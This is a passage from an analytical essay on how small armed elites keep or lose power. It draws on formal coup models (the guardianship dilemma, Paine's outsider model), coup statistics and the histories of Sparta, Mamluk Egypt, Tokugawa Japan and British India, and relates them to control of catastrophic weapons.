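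In this model, a small increase in power is worth λH(1 − H) per unit to a group whose chance of winning is H. This value is highest when H is 1/2 and very small when the group is almost certain to win or lose. If all N groups are equally powerful, H is 1/N and the value is λ(N − 1)/N².

Suppose λ is 4 and each group gives up 0.3 to maintain its last unit of power. That unit is worth 1 to each of two equal groups, 0.306 to each of twelve and 0.284 to each of thirteen. Equality can therefore last among twelve groups but not thirteen, because maintaining full power isn't worthwhile for any of the thirteen. Once some groups pull ahead, the others stop trying to catch up and let their remaining power decay, while the leaders, still close rivals, keep building theirs. Papazyan concludes that in a large society only a dictatorship or a small oligarchy is stable. In this example there could be at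 most twelve equal oligarchs, provided they were strong enough to leave everyone else with almost no chance.

The sociologist Robert Michels claimed in 1911 that power in any large group ends up with a few people, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Papazyan's model gives a possible reason, but he does not test it against data, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- **Nobody forms coalitions.** Boehm's hunter-gatherers stayed equal by joining forces against bullies, which is impossible in the model. If millions of people organised themselves into a few large blocs, N would be small and equality could last.
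- **Nobody produces anything.** The groups fight over a prize that somebody else supplies, so the powerful never need the work of the powerless.
- **The prize stays the same size as the population grows.** In an extension, Papazyan finds that more equal societies can survive if resources grow fast enough.
- **People ignore the future.** If they are patient enough, the result reverses, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to have the maximum amount of power.

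The model is most convincing when it explains why people who have already lost stay quiet. They will do so if they think a small gain in power would not be worth what it would take to get it, whether or not they believe their rulers have any right to rule.

### Russell's scientific society

In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1953), the philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that modern technology would make this kind of submission permanent. He was writing about oligarchies, which he defined as systems in which only part of the community has ultimate power, and he was thinking mainly of the Nazi and Soviet dictatorships. He argued that a government can suppress rival opinions if it controls the schools, the paper supply and broadcasting, and that modern weapons make popular risings impossible. A revolution can then succeed only if a considerable part of the armed forces supports it. Rulers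 can keep soldiers loyal by letting them live better than ordinary workers, which is easier the worse the workers are treated.

He described Soviet workers who could not strike or elect representatives and who lived at bare subsistence, with millions of forced labourers below them. British workers, by contrast, had benefited from a quarrel within the elite. Landowners sided with factory workers, industrialists sided with farm workers, and Parliament passed laws that helped both groups of workers.

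Russell also imagined rulers who bred the population for docility until a revolt became as unthinkable as "an organized insurrection of sheep against the practice of eating mutton". He thought a government might deliberately make people too weak to resist, as Hume had supposed nature might do to some creatures.

Bertrand Russell could see no way for the subjects of a scientific dictatorship to free themselves from within, but he expected it to lose to freer countries. He argued that dictators interfere with science, as Hitler did when he would not tolerate Jewish physicists and Stalin did when he imposed Trofim Lysenko's false biology. He also thought that a secure ruling class becomes lazy, and that if it encourages initiative near the top, it risks a palace revolution. He concluded that a scientific dictatorship would not last unless it became worldwide.

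Events have only partly supported him. He predicted that within fifteen years Soviet military technology would be markedly inferior to that of the West, but in that time the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and tested the largest nuclear bomb ever built. It did fall behind later, especially in computing. He was also too pessimistic about revolt from within, since mass protests helped bring down most of eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. The armed forces mostly did not fight to save those governments, so his point about the army may still be right.

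Russell also asked what would make a scientific society stable, and gave four conditions:

1. A single world government has a monopoly of armed force.
2. Prosperity is widespread, so that no part of the world has reason to envy another.
3. Birth rates are low everywhere, so that the world's population hardly grows.
4. People have room for initiative in work and play, and power is as widely spread as an orderly society permits.

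Russell's world government would be the only holder of the most dangerous weapons, as Bostrom's global authority might be. This is a serious danger because Russell expected a scientific dictatorship to be defeated mainly by free rivals, and a dictator who captured the world government would have none. Stability would then depend on armed force, and freedom would depend on meeting his condition that power be spread.

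The condition about initiative rests on his view of human nature. He thought too much restraint makes energetic people rebellious and quiet people apathetic, and that many would secretly welcome a war as an escape from routine. He recommended long paid holidays, with dangerous sports such as mountaineering for those who wanted them. This advice is relevant to a society with a dangerous technology, which has good reason to worry about people who are bored and angry enough to destroy things.

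### What willing acceptance depends on

Together, these arguments support four conditions that make people more likely to accept the holders' rule, though not all equally well.

| Condition | Why it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The holders need the people's labour | Workers can strike, and the holders lose if they ruin them | The holders ban strikes, force people to work or replace them |
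| The people share in prosperity | A revolt offers them less and puts more at risk | The holders stop sharing once a threat has passed |
| The people believe the rule is legitimate | They obey without constant force and expect others to obey | Belief collapses, or rests only on propaganda |
| People can enter the elite | Ambitious people can gain more by joining than by fighting | The holders close the routes, or newcomers try to seize power |

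Shared prosperity is the best-supported condition, because the revolt calculation, Acemoglu and Robinson's model and Russell's analysis all depend on it. The case for legitimacy rests mainly on Hume's argument and the success of unarmed uprisings. The need for labour helps only if workers can refuse to work, as the Soviet camps show.

The argument that routes into the elite make people accept its rule is the weakest. Russell comes closest to making it when he says that every energetic person should be able to hope to influence the government of some group. Hume says that a wealthy class with no place in the constitution may remain powerless for centuries, whereas one with even a small share of power can gradually enlarge it, as the House of Commons did. But Papazyan's laggards have no way into the elite and cause no trouble. Closing the routes may lead people to resign themselves instead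 of revolting, at least when they have no realistic chance of winning.

None of the four conditions is necessary for stability. If p is low enough, holders can ignore all four and still be safe from the people, but they then depend entirely on the loyalty of those who guard them and operate their weapons.

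## What stops the armed few from turning on each other or on their rulers?

In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum, whom it was supposed to protect, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took power. On 29 August 2026 Tchiani himself faced a coup attempt. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reported that mutinous soldiers tried to enter the presidential palace and that the same guard that had overthrown Bazoum pushed them back. A diplomatic source said that Russian forces then helped the guard retake an air base.

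Rulers who need protection face the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect them from rebels or foreign enemies may also be strong enough to overthrow them. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, with crowds, rebels, assassins and invaders causing the rest.

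### Who is in the elite?

Rulers, generals, junior officers and technicians may all belong to the armed elite, but they want different things. Salah Ben Hammou, a coup scholar, explains in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that Niger's military ruler, Tchiani, gave sensitive posts to senior officers with personal ties to him, while lower-ranking soldiers bore the burden of a war against jihadists that they had little say in. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over bad living conditions and missing supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

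A ruler can often satisfy a discontented general with a better job, but allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* points out that this doesn't help a platoon without ammunition. The soldiers who mutinied in August 2026 were mostly young men from front-line units.

The size of the elite may matter too. *Coups* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, extends selectorate theory, which explains politics by how many supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. It concludes that coups are likely when this group is near the size at which its members gain least from belonging, which is small or intermediate. In selectorate theory, members of a tiny group can each receive lavish rewards and members of a very large one benefit from good public services, but those in between get little of either. If this is right, a few dozen richly rewarded holders of the technology may be more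 reliable than a few thousand with modest privileges.

### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma overlooks the fact that an army that seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012 during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, and the rebellion continued after the coup.

Their model has two players, a ruler and a general, who act in this order:

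1. The ruler chooses a general, including how competent he is and which social group he comes from, and gives him an army.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup.
3. An enemy attacks, whatever the general has done. It can be a foreign state or a rebel movement.
4. The general fights the enemy, unless he has failed in a coup, in which case the ruler has to fight it herself.

Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. If he stays loyal and defeats the enemy, he gets b, the benefit that people like him already receive from the regime. A coup attempt reduces his payoff by c whether or not it succeeds.

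Let s be the strength of his army, which is its resources multiplied by his competence, and let T be the strength of the enemy. The ruler's own security forces have a strength of 1. A coup then succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the army defeats the enemy with probability s/(s + T). The general compares two payoffs:

- Loyalty: b × s/(s + T)
- Coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.3 in their graphs. With those values and an army of strength 4, the general has an 80 per cent chance of winning a coup.

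| Enemy's strength (T) | Chance of defeating it | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
| 12 | 25% | 0.06 | −0.10 | Loyalty |

The general switches to loyalty when the enemy's strength reaches about 3.3. He bears the burden of a coup whether or not he survives the enemy, but he enjoys power only if he survives, so a more dangerous enemy makes seizing power less attractive.

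The ruler can also keep the general loyal when the enemy is weak. Against an enemy of strength 1, she could cut the army's strength from 4 to about 2.2, though its chance of winning would fall from 80 to 69 per cent. Or she could choose a general from a more privileged group, who would stay loyal even with the larger army if b were at least 0.425.

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore always prevent a coup, sometimes by leaving the country badly defended. McMahon and Slantchev attribute real coups to uncertainty, because generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do. Suppose a ruler expects an enemy of strength 4 and provides an army of strength 4, but her general discovers that the enemy's strength is only 1 and attempts a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's example, he can be sixteen times as competent as she is. She then has a one-in-five chance of defeating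 him and, if she succeeds, a one-in-five chance of defeating the enemy without him, so her overall chance of surviving is 4 per cent.

The opposite mistake is less disastrous for her. If she provides an army of strength 2.2 and the enemy turns out to be strong, the general stays loyal, but his chance of winning is 35 per cent instead of 50. Allowing for the cost of each army, she should choose the larger army only if she is at least about 96 per cent sure that the enemy is strong.

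The model predicts fewer coups in wartime, when nobody can doubt that the enemy is dangerous, and McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found this pattern. Coups may also be rarer in wartime because soldiers at the front have less opportunity to seize the capital and plotters may not know who would join them.

Recent coups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, fit the model badly. Soldiers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger during severe insurgencies, which they gave as their reason. The model assumes that the army fights equally well under either ruler, but these soldiers said their governments were losing the war. If plotters facing an enemy of strength 4 believe a coup would raise their chance of defeating it from 50 to 75 per cent, their payoff from a coup rises from 0.10 to 0.30, more than twice the payoff from loyalty. A strong enemy therefore protects a ruler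 only while soldiers think she is at least as good at fighting it as they would be.

### An army can also stand aside

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general eventually has to fight the enemy. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds another way for him to betray the ruler: he can stay in barracks while a crowd or a rebel army removes her. Paine calls such challengers outsiders. He excludes separatists from his data because they do not directly threaten the regime's survival.

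The formal conditions are in Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*. Let v be what the army gains from the present ruler and w what it would gain under the outsiders if it let them win. If it fights, it defeats them with probability p. If it fights and loses, it keeps only a fraction g of w. The army stays loyal if v is at least

w × [(1 − g)/p + g]

Suppose g is 0.5 and w is 0.4. When the army has a 50 per cent chance of defeating the outsiders, the ruler has to offer it 0.6. If the outsiders become stronger and the army's chance falls to 25 per cent, she has to offer 1.0. Here a stronger threat makes the army less loyal, because soldiers who expect to keep their jobs would rather not die for a ruler who will probably fall. This is the reverse of McMahon and Slantchev's result.

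If the outsiders intend to destroy the whole elite, w might be only 0.05, and an offer of 0.125 would be enough. Paine therefore expects a competent army to stay loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime. A professional army has good prospects after a change of ruler because it is useful to almost any government. So a dictator may distrust it even if it never plans a coup, and may prefer a weaker force whose members depend on him personally.

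Both kinds of betrayal can happen in one crisis. In October 2025, after weeks of youth-led protests in Madagascar, the army removed President Andry Rajoelina and a colonel took his place. But armies have often saved their rulers. *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, an article by protest researchers that kolaking posted, reports that mass protest was associated with the fall of autocracies from the early 1980s until roughly the Arab Spring of 2011, but finds no systematic link from then until 2019. The researchers do not know why. If rulers have become better at keeping their soldiers loyal, the outsiders in Paine's model matter less than they did.

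### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Political scientists call the methods rulers use to prevent coups by their own armies *coup-proofing*. E-International Relations' *When Military Coups d'état Become Acts of Social Justice* lists several: recruiting soldiers with ethnic, religious or personal ties to the ruler, splitting the security forces into rival groups, rotating officers often, letting them get rich, and finding foreign allies.

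Soldiers recruited from a favoured group are better off under the present ruler than they would be under any likely successor. In apartheid South Africa, only whites could serve in combat roles. The ruling council that took over Burundi in 1966 had 17 officers, most of them from the Tutsi minority and only three from the Hutu majority. Some rulers have used foreigners or slaves, such as the mamluks, who had no local family to fight for.

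Rival forces make a coup harder because plotters must defeat or win over more than one. According to Paine, who relies on the political scientist Lisa Blaydes, Iraq's ruling party built up separate units such as the Republican Guard, while the army grew from roughly 50,000 in 1968 to almost a million in 1988. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, retreating soldiers mutinied and joined uprisings that nearly toppled the regime. The Republican Guard put down the uprisings because its members had a great deal to lose if Saddam Hussein fell.

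Building a second force to counter the army can also go badly wrong. Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. It did not stop the army from removing him in 2019, and the two forces have been at war since April 2023. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* puts the death toll in the tens of thousands.

Rotation keeps officers from building a personal following, but it also keeps them from getting to know their troops. Purges remove suspects, but they give officers who think they are next a reason to strike first. After a reported plot in August 2025, Mali's rulers arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel. Later that year they forced several other senior officers to retire, including a former intelligence chief. The political scientist Philip Roessler, whose work McMahon and Slantchev discuss,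 found this problem in sub-Saharan Africa, where precautions against a rival group could provoke the violence they were meant to prevent. A ruler risked a civil war by driving the group out of the army and a coup by leaving it in.

Most of these methods make an army worse at fighting. After 1991 Saddam, short of money, recruited more officers from around his home town of Tikrit, favouring loyalty over competence. Rich rulers can reduce this problem by paying for both a professional army and a loyal guard, as Iraq did during its oil boom. Niger has much less to spend. Since 2023 its presidential guard has had the best equipment and the safest postings, while the regular units fighting the jihadists have suffered the losses. This protected Tchiani from his guard but gave the rest of the army a reason to attack him, and the regular units mutinied.

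Some economists have argued that a ruler might choose incompetent officers on purpose, because a less able commander is less likely to notice when the enemy is weak and a betrayal would be safe. McMahon and Slantchev reply that competence costs a ruler nothing while weapons are expensive, so she does better to hire an able general and give him a smaller army. Their argument is convincing if a coup is the only danger, but it doesn't answer Paine, whose dictator fears that an able army would do well without him.

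### How often do coups happen?

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Attempts succeeded 54 per cent of the time, or 41 per cent if the conspiracies count as failures. The true success rate for all plots must be lower, because some collapse unrecorded.

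The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup more narrowly, as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *coups and regimes*, a working paper based on their data, counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Plotters presumably wait for a good moment, so this does not mean that a coup launched at random would have an even chance.

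There was about one coup attempt for every 25 years of a country's existence, and one success for every 50. A country with average risk would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one successful coup in 50 years, but hardly any country is average. Bolivia had 23 attempts, Venezuela had 13 that all failed, and eleven countries account for almost a third of the total. Brewer (2026) observes in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* that coups also tend to lead to more coups.

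Africa had ten successful coups between August 2020 and November 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Half took place in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, the three Sahel countries with jihadist insurgencies. Other officers removed the leader of Burkina Faso's first 2022 coup after eight months. Coup attempts in Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026 failed.

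Soldiers who seize power have been slow to give it up. Niger's junta has extended its rule to at least 2030. In November 2026, a year after taking power, Guinea-Bissau's rulers postponed the presidential election until November 2028, as allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years* reports.

### If the weapon could destroy everyone

None of these models includes a weapon that could end civilisation, and no coup has yet led to the use of a nuclear weapon. The models' implications for a dangerous technology are therefore inferences.

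A split within the elite would be more dangerous. Suppose a state that holds such a weapon has the average risk of a coup attempt, 4 per cent a year, and one attempt in a hundred leads to catastrophic use. Its yearly risk from coups alone is then 4 in 10,000. Two such states would have a combined risk of about 8 in 10,000, which exceeds Sotos's thousand-year limit of about 7 in 10,000 for all holders together. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the average rate may be too high for nuclear states, several of which have had no coup attempt since they acquired the bomb. Pakistan's army took power in 1999, a year after the country declared itself a nuclear power, but no one used a nuclear weapon.

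The armed few may hold back partly because a nuclear bomb is little help in a coup. Plotters need to capture the leader, occupy a few buildings and persuade other units to join them or stay out of the way. They can't use a bomb against a rival in the same city without destroying themselves and the government they want to run. McMahon and Slantchev make a similar point about submarines and fighter jets, which may help against a foreign enemy without being very useful in a coup.

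Even so, the weapon might make a coup by ordinary soldiers more tempting. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general hesitates because he would have to face the enemy after seizing power. If nuclear weapons deterred every foreign attack, he would take over a country that was already safe. The ruler would need less of an army for defence, but with the same values as before, the strongest army she could trust would also fall, from 2.2 times the strength of her own security forces when facing a weak enemy to about 1.2 times.

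A faction that controlled the weapon could also use it to threaten a distant city or warn off foreign troops like those who helped Tchiani. Such threats are hard to believe if carrying them out would kill the people who make them, though a rival might not want to test them. An engineered pathogen is different because a few people could release it without an army's cooperation, and nobody could confine it to the rival's supporters.

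The usual methods of coup-proofing also look worse with such a weapon. If a ruler gives it to two rival forces, each can deter the other, but more groups then hold it, and a war between them like Sudan's could destroy far more than one country. Choosing operators for loyalty over competence makes accidents more likely. Rulers can instead require several people to approve a launch, or try to replace soldiers who might refuse orders with obedient machines, but either change raises the question of who controls the approval process or the machines.

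Paine's model also suggests that skilled operators of nuclear weapons have little reason to risk a catastrophe for a falling ruler, because almost any successor government would value them. Much of the Soviet Union's missile force went on to serve Russia after 1991. A ruler who wanted more loyalty could recruit operators who would lose everything if he fell, as Saddam did with the Republican Guard. But he would then be giving control of the weapon to the people with the least reason to hold back in a defeat.

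## How long did past societies with an armed elite last, and how did they end?

Armed minorities have sometimes ruled much larger populations for centuries, as in Sparta, Mamluk Egypt, Tokugawa Japan and British India. Their rulers had to keep rivals, guards and subjects from overthrowing them, as would the holders of a weapon with which one person could kill millions. None of these rulers had such a weapon.

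### Sparta and the helots

The Spartans conquered the neighbouring region of Messenia, probably between about 730 and 600 BC, and made most of its people helots, unfree labourers who farmed the land for them. Sparta's home region, Laconia, had helots too. Because helots grew their food, Spartan citizens could train full-time as heavy infantry. Their spears and shields were much like those of other Greeks, so their advantage came from skill and discipline.

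Herodotus says Sparta had about 8,000 citizen soldiers in 480 BC. Nobody counted the helots, and modern estimates of their number range from under 100,000 to about 200,000. Citizens and their families may have made up a tenth to a fifth of the population.

The Spartans relied on terror to control the helots, whom they did not fully disarm because they took thousands of them to war as light troops. Every year their magistrates declared war on the helots, which allowed a citizen to kill one without religious guilt. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once promised freedom to the helots who had served best in war. About 2,000 came forward, and the Spartans secretly killed them, reasoning that the first to claim freedom would be the first to rebel.

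Sparta's helots rebelled after an earthquake around 464 BC and held a mountain in Messenia for years, until Sparta let them leave the country. Poorer free men were dangerous as well. In about 399 BC, according to Xenophon, Cinadon, who was not a full citizen, took a possible recruit for a revolt to the marketplace and told him to count the citizens. There were about 40, among more than 4,000 other people. Cinadon pointed out that the crowd could arm itself with the knives, axes and sickles on sale there. The recruit informed the authorities, who arrested Cinadon before he could act.

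Meanwhile, Sparta's elite was shrinking. A man who could not pay his share of the communal meals lost his citizenship, and fewer people came to own the land. By 371 BC there were perhaps 1,300 citizen soldiers, a fall of about 1.7 per cent a year since 480 BC. That year the Thebans killed about 400 of them, almost a third, at the battle of Leuctra. A Theban army then invaded and freed Messenia. In Laconia, more than 6,000 helots took up arms for Sparta when it offered them freedom, and the city survived as a minor power.

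### The Mamluk sultanate

Egypt's rulers bought boys as slave soldiers, called mamluks, and trained them as mounted archers. The boys came at first mostly from the Eurasian steppe and later from the Caucasus. In 1250 the mamluks mutinied, murdered the sultan and took over Egypt and Syria, which they ruled for 267 years. The British general John Glubb, quoted on the blog Isegoria, thought the case unusual because its dates are so exact.

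The sultan's own mamluks seldom numbered much more than 10,000, in a population of several million. They had the best horses and a skill that took years to learn. Their sons usually could not join the top units, because sultans preferred to buy new boys, who owed everything to their master.

This did not make the boys loyal to the next master. LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate* describes how three early sultans lost power. In 1257 Shajar al-Durr, the widow of an earlier sultan, had her new husband, the sultan Aybak, strangled. Aybak's son had her beaten to death. Two years later the commander Qutuz deposed the son, because he thought a stronger ruler was needed to face the approaching Mongols. Qutuz defeated the Mongols in 1260, and other mamluks murdered him on the way home.

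Mamluk Egypt had more than fifty reigns in 267 years, an average of about five years each. England had fifteen in the same period. But the new sultan nearly always came from the same military class and needed the same supply of slave boys, so a coup replaced the ruler without changing the system.

Poverty and gunpowder eventually ended mamluk rule. According to a textbook from UEN Pressbooks, the mamluks raised taxes to cope with inflation but collected less, could not maintain the irrigation networks, and lost customs revenue when the Portuguese found a sea route to Asia. The mamluks had used cannon in sieges since the fourteenth century, but they were slow to take up handguns, which were awkward to use on horseback and let a man with a few weeks' training kill a master archer. Sultans instead gave the guns to black slaves and other men of low rank. When one young sultan favoured his gunners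 in 1498, the mamluks killed the gunners' commander and made the sultan disband the unit.

The Ottomans had built their army around handguns. In 1516 they defeated the mamluks in Syria with field guns and infantry, helped by a mamluk governor who deserted during the battle. They took Cairo in 1517 and appointed the deserter as governor of Egypt. Mamluk households later regained much of their influence and kept it until Muhammad Ali, another Ottoman governor, massacred their leaders in 1811.

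### Did Japan give up the gun?

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was reuniting Japan after more than a century of civil war, ordered peasants to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. The Tokugawa family took power after his death and ruled as shoguns, or military governors, until 1868. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, made up about 6 per cent of the population.

Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the period famous among people interested in disarmament. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), he argued that Japan, whose guns were arguably better than Europe's by 1575, gave them up after 1637 and returned to the sword for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews presented this as the only such reversal in history. If Perrin was right, a society can give up a weapon it knows how to make.

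Japanese historians reject the claim. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that the first article of the 1588 order lists guns, but the second mentions only swords. The order's main purpose was to distinguish samurai, who could wear both a long and a short sword, from everyone else. Peasants kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the samurai had 200. After the Christian and peasant uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639. Enomoto traces Japan's present gun laws to the American occupation, which disarmed the population after 1945.

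Part of Perrin's story is accurate. The shogunate restricted gunmaking to approved workshops and paid some gunsmiths whether or not they made guns, so that they would not sell any secretly. The gunsmiths of Sakai made almost 3,900 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year around 1700. Flintlocks reached Japan by 1643, but hardly anyone adopted them. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes the historian Peter Lorge as saying that Perrin was simply wrong, but partly defends Perrin. Japan stopped improving its guns and kept the ones it had. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became a farm tool for peasants and a mark of rank for their rulers.

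None of this supports Perrin's wider lessons. He also thought Japan had proved that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life. Watt (1979) could not see how, though his review, *A Giant Step Back*, was largely friendly.

Peasants with guns protested often but very rarely shot at their lords. Enomoto gives several reasons. Under a 1610 law, everyone in a village would be put to death if villagers used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villagers also had less need to fight because they could take such disputes to court. Historians think there was also a tacit agreement that protesters would fire guns only as signals and lords would not fire on protesters. Lords kept to it partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. Villages also controlled their own guns. One refused to renew a man's gun permission because he had selfish tendencies, and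 gave his gun to somebody more trustworthy.

The shogunate worried more about other lords. It required more than 260 of them to keep compounds in Edo, now Tokyo, and to travel there every other year, according to *Inventing the Samurai* in Engelsberg Ideas. Their wives and heirs lived there permanently, in effect as hostages. Guards on the roads checked for guns being brought into the city and for women leaving it.

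After 1638 Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. It was largely closed to foreigners, and no neighbour pressed it to keep up militarily. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853. The shogunate had to let the lords rearm, and the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū bought modern rifles and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new leaders were mostly samurai, but they wanted a modern army, so they conscripted commoners. In 1876 they banned nearly everyone except soldiers and police from wearing swords.

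### British India after 1857

In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled, and many Indian gunners took their cannon with them. The Company had at least five Indian soldiers for every European. British troops and loyal Indian regiments put down the rebellion. The British government took over from the Company and reorganised the army to prevent another rebellion.

A royal commission recommended one European soldier for every two Indians in Bengal, and one for every three in Madras and Bombay. The British kept nearly all the artillery, apart from light mountain guns, and for decades they gave Indian soldiers older rifles than British soldiers had. They also recruited from groups they hoped would not unite. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wanted regiments so different that Sikhs would fire on Hindus, and Gurkhas on either.

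Officials also took weapons from civilians. They collected more than a million in Awadh, a centre of the rebellion, though most were not guns. The Arms Act of 1878 required a licence for firearms and many other weapons, but the government exempted Europeans. Gandhi, who later led campaigns of nonviolent resistance, called the disarming of a whole nation the blackest of Britain's misdeeds in India.

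By 1901 there were about 75,000 British soldiers in India among 294 million people, or one for nearly 4,000. They were too few to hold the country alone, so Britain also depended on Indian soldiers, police, clerks, landowners and princes.

The restrictions made the army safer for the British but less useful against a strong enemy, and the world wars forced Britain to relax them. By 1945 the Indian army had about 2.5 million men and thousands of Indian officers. In February 1946 around 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied, and British commanders doubted that Indian troops would suppress a general revolt. Nationalist campaigns had made India hard to govern, Britain was nearly bankrupt, and its new government wanted to leave. Britain left in August 1947, although its forces still had far better weapons than any Indian opponent. The worst violence was among Indians during the partition of the country,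 when between several hundred thousand and two million people were killed.

### What the four have in common

| | Sparta | Mamluk sultanate | Japan | British India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the elite held | Full-time infantry training | Warhorses and skill in mounted archery | Military rank and control of gunmaking | Artillery and newer rifles |
| Share of the population | Perhaps 10–20%, later much less | Well under 1% | About 6% | Under 0.1% |
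| How it controlled the rest | Terror and informers | Imported soldiers with no local ties | Hostages, gun licences, a tacit pact | Troop ratios, rival regiments, the Arms Act |
| How long it lasted | Roughly 250–350 years in Messenia | 267 years | 280 years | 90 years |
| What ended it | Defeat by Thebes after citizen numbers had collapsed | Defeat by the Ottomans, with help from a deserter | A foreign threat, then rebellion by lords | Costly wars, mass resistance and withdrawal |

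People without good weapons did not overthrow the elite on their own in any of these cases. The Messenians needed a Theban army, and Egypt's peasants had almost no part in the mamluks' fall. Indians came closest, mainly by refusing to cooperate.

Foreign powers contributed to the end every time, though not always by defeating the elite in war. The American squadron in Japan fought no battle, and Britain was on the winning side in both world wars. Elites had often weakened themselves against foreign powers by trying to protect their position at home, which is the guardianship dilemma applied to a whole class instead of one ruler. The mamluks disbanded their own gunners, the Tokugawa let gunmaking stagnate, and the Spartans would not admit enough new citizens to replace those they lost.

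Losing a technical lead explains the mamluks' defeat well and partly explains the shogunate's fall. It does not explain Sparta's decline, since Sparta had no such lead, or the end of British rule in India, where Britain never lost its lead. Japan is evidence that stability does not require a monopoly on the best weapons, because for much of the shogunate peasants had plenty of guns about as good as the samurai's.

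Division within the elite had very different effects in Egypt and Japan. The mamluks fought over the throne for 267 years but kept their shared privileges, while one serious split among Japan's lords was enough to end the shogunate. This may be because mamluk rebels wanted to run the existing system, whereas the lords who won in 1868 came to believe that Japan needed a new one to defend itself.

### Is two or three centuries a long time?

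The median premodern society lasted around 200 years, according to *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*. If a state had the same chance of ending every year, that median would imply a yearly risk of about 0.35 per cent, and 38 per cent of states would last at least 280 years, as Japan's arrangement did. Japan and the mamluks therefore lasted longer than the median, but not remarkably so.

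The risk may not be constant, however. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate the risk of death at each age, to hundreds of premodern states. It found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A few states therefore last for a very long time, whereas the risk of death in humans doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. If the risk for states started at zero, rose steadily for 200 years and then stayed level, with the median lifespan still at 200 years, about 29 per cent of states would reach 280 years.

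Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of 324 states over five thousand years. One of the study's researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, thinks that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions already present inside a society. Sparta is a good example, because a city with 8,000 citizen soldiers could have absorbed the loss of 400. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that inequality, environmental damage, growing complexity and exploitative institutions may make states more fragile as they age, but their analysis of lifespans cannot show which of these is responsible.

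An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman, covering 42 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, found that an empire's risk of ending did not change with age, so it was the same at 20 years as at 200. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, considers that sample too limited, though he is not neutral, because he co-wrote the study that found the risk rises with age. He acknowledges a different weakness in his own list of over 440 states. Its dates follow historians' conventions, so an "end" can be a complete collapse, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire.

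Figures for how long states lasted may understate how long an armed elite can last, because an elite can keep power after its state ends. Warriors dominated Japan under three successive shogunates from 1185 to 1868, so a list of states would show three endings in nearly 700 years of rule by the same class. The mamluks also had power in Egypt long after their state had gone.

Some researchers blame decline on size. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the territory of fourteen empires, including the British:

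rate of change = r × x × (1 − e^(αt))

Here x is the empire's area, t is years since its peak (negative before it), r is its underlying rate of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of administration grows. The empire expands until the peak because the bracket is positive, then shrinks as the bracket turns negative. For Britain α is about 7 per cent a year, so the burden doubles every ten years. Roman and colleagues point out that Britain's Colonial Service grew by about 5 to 7 per cent a year between 1900 and 1954.

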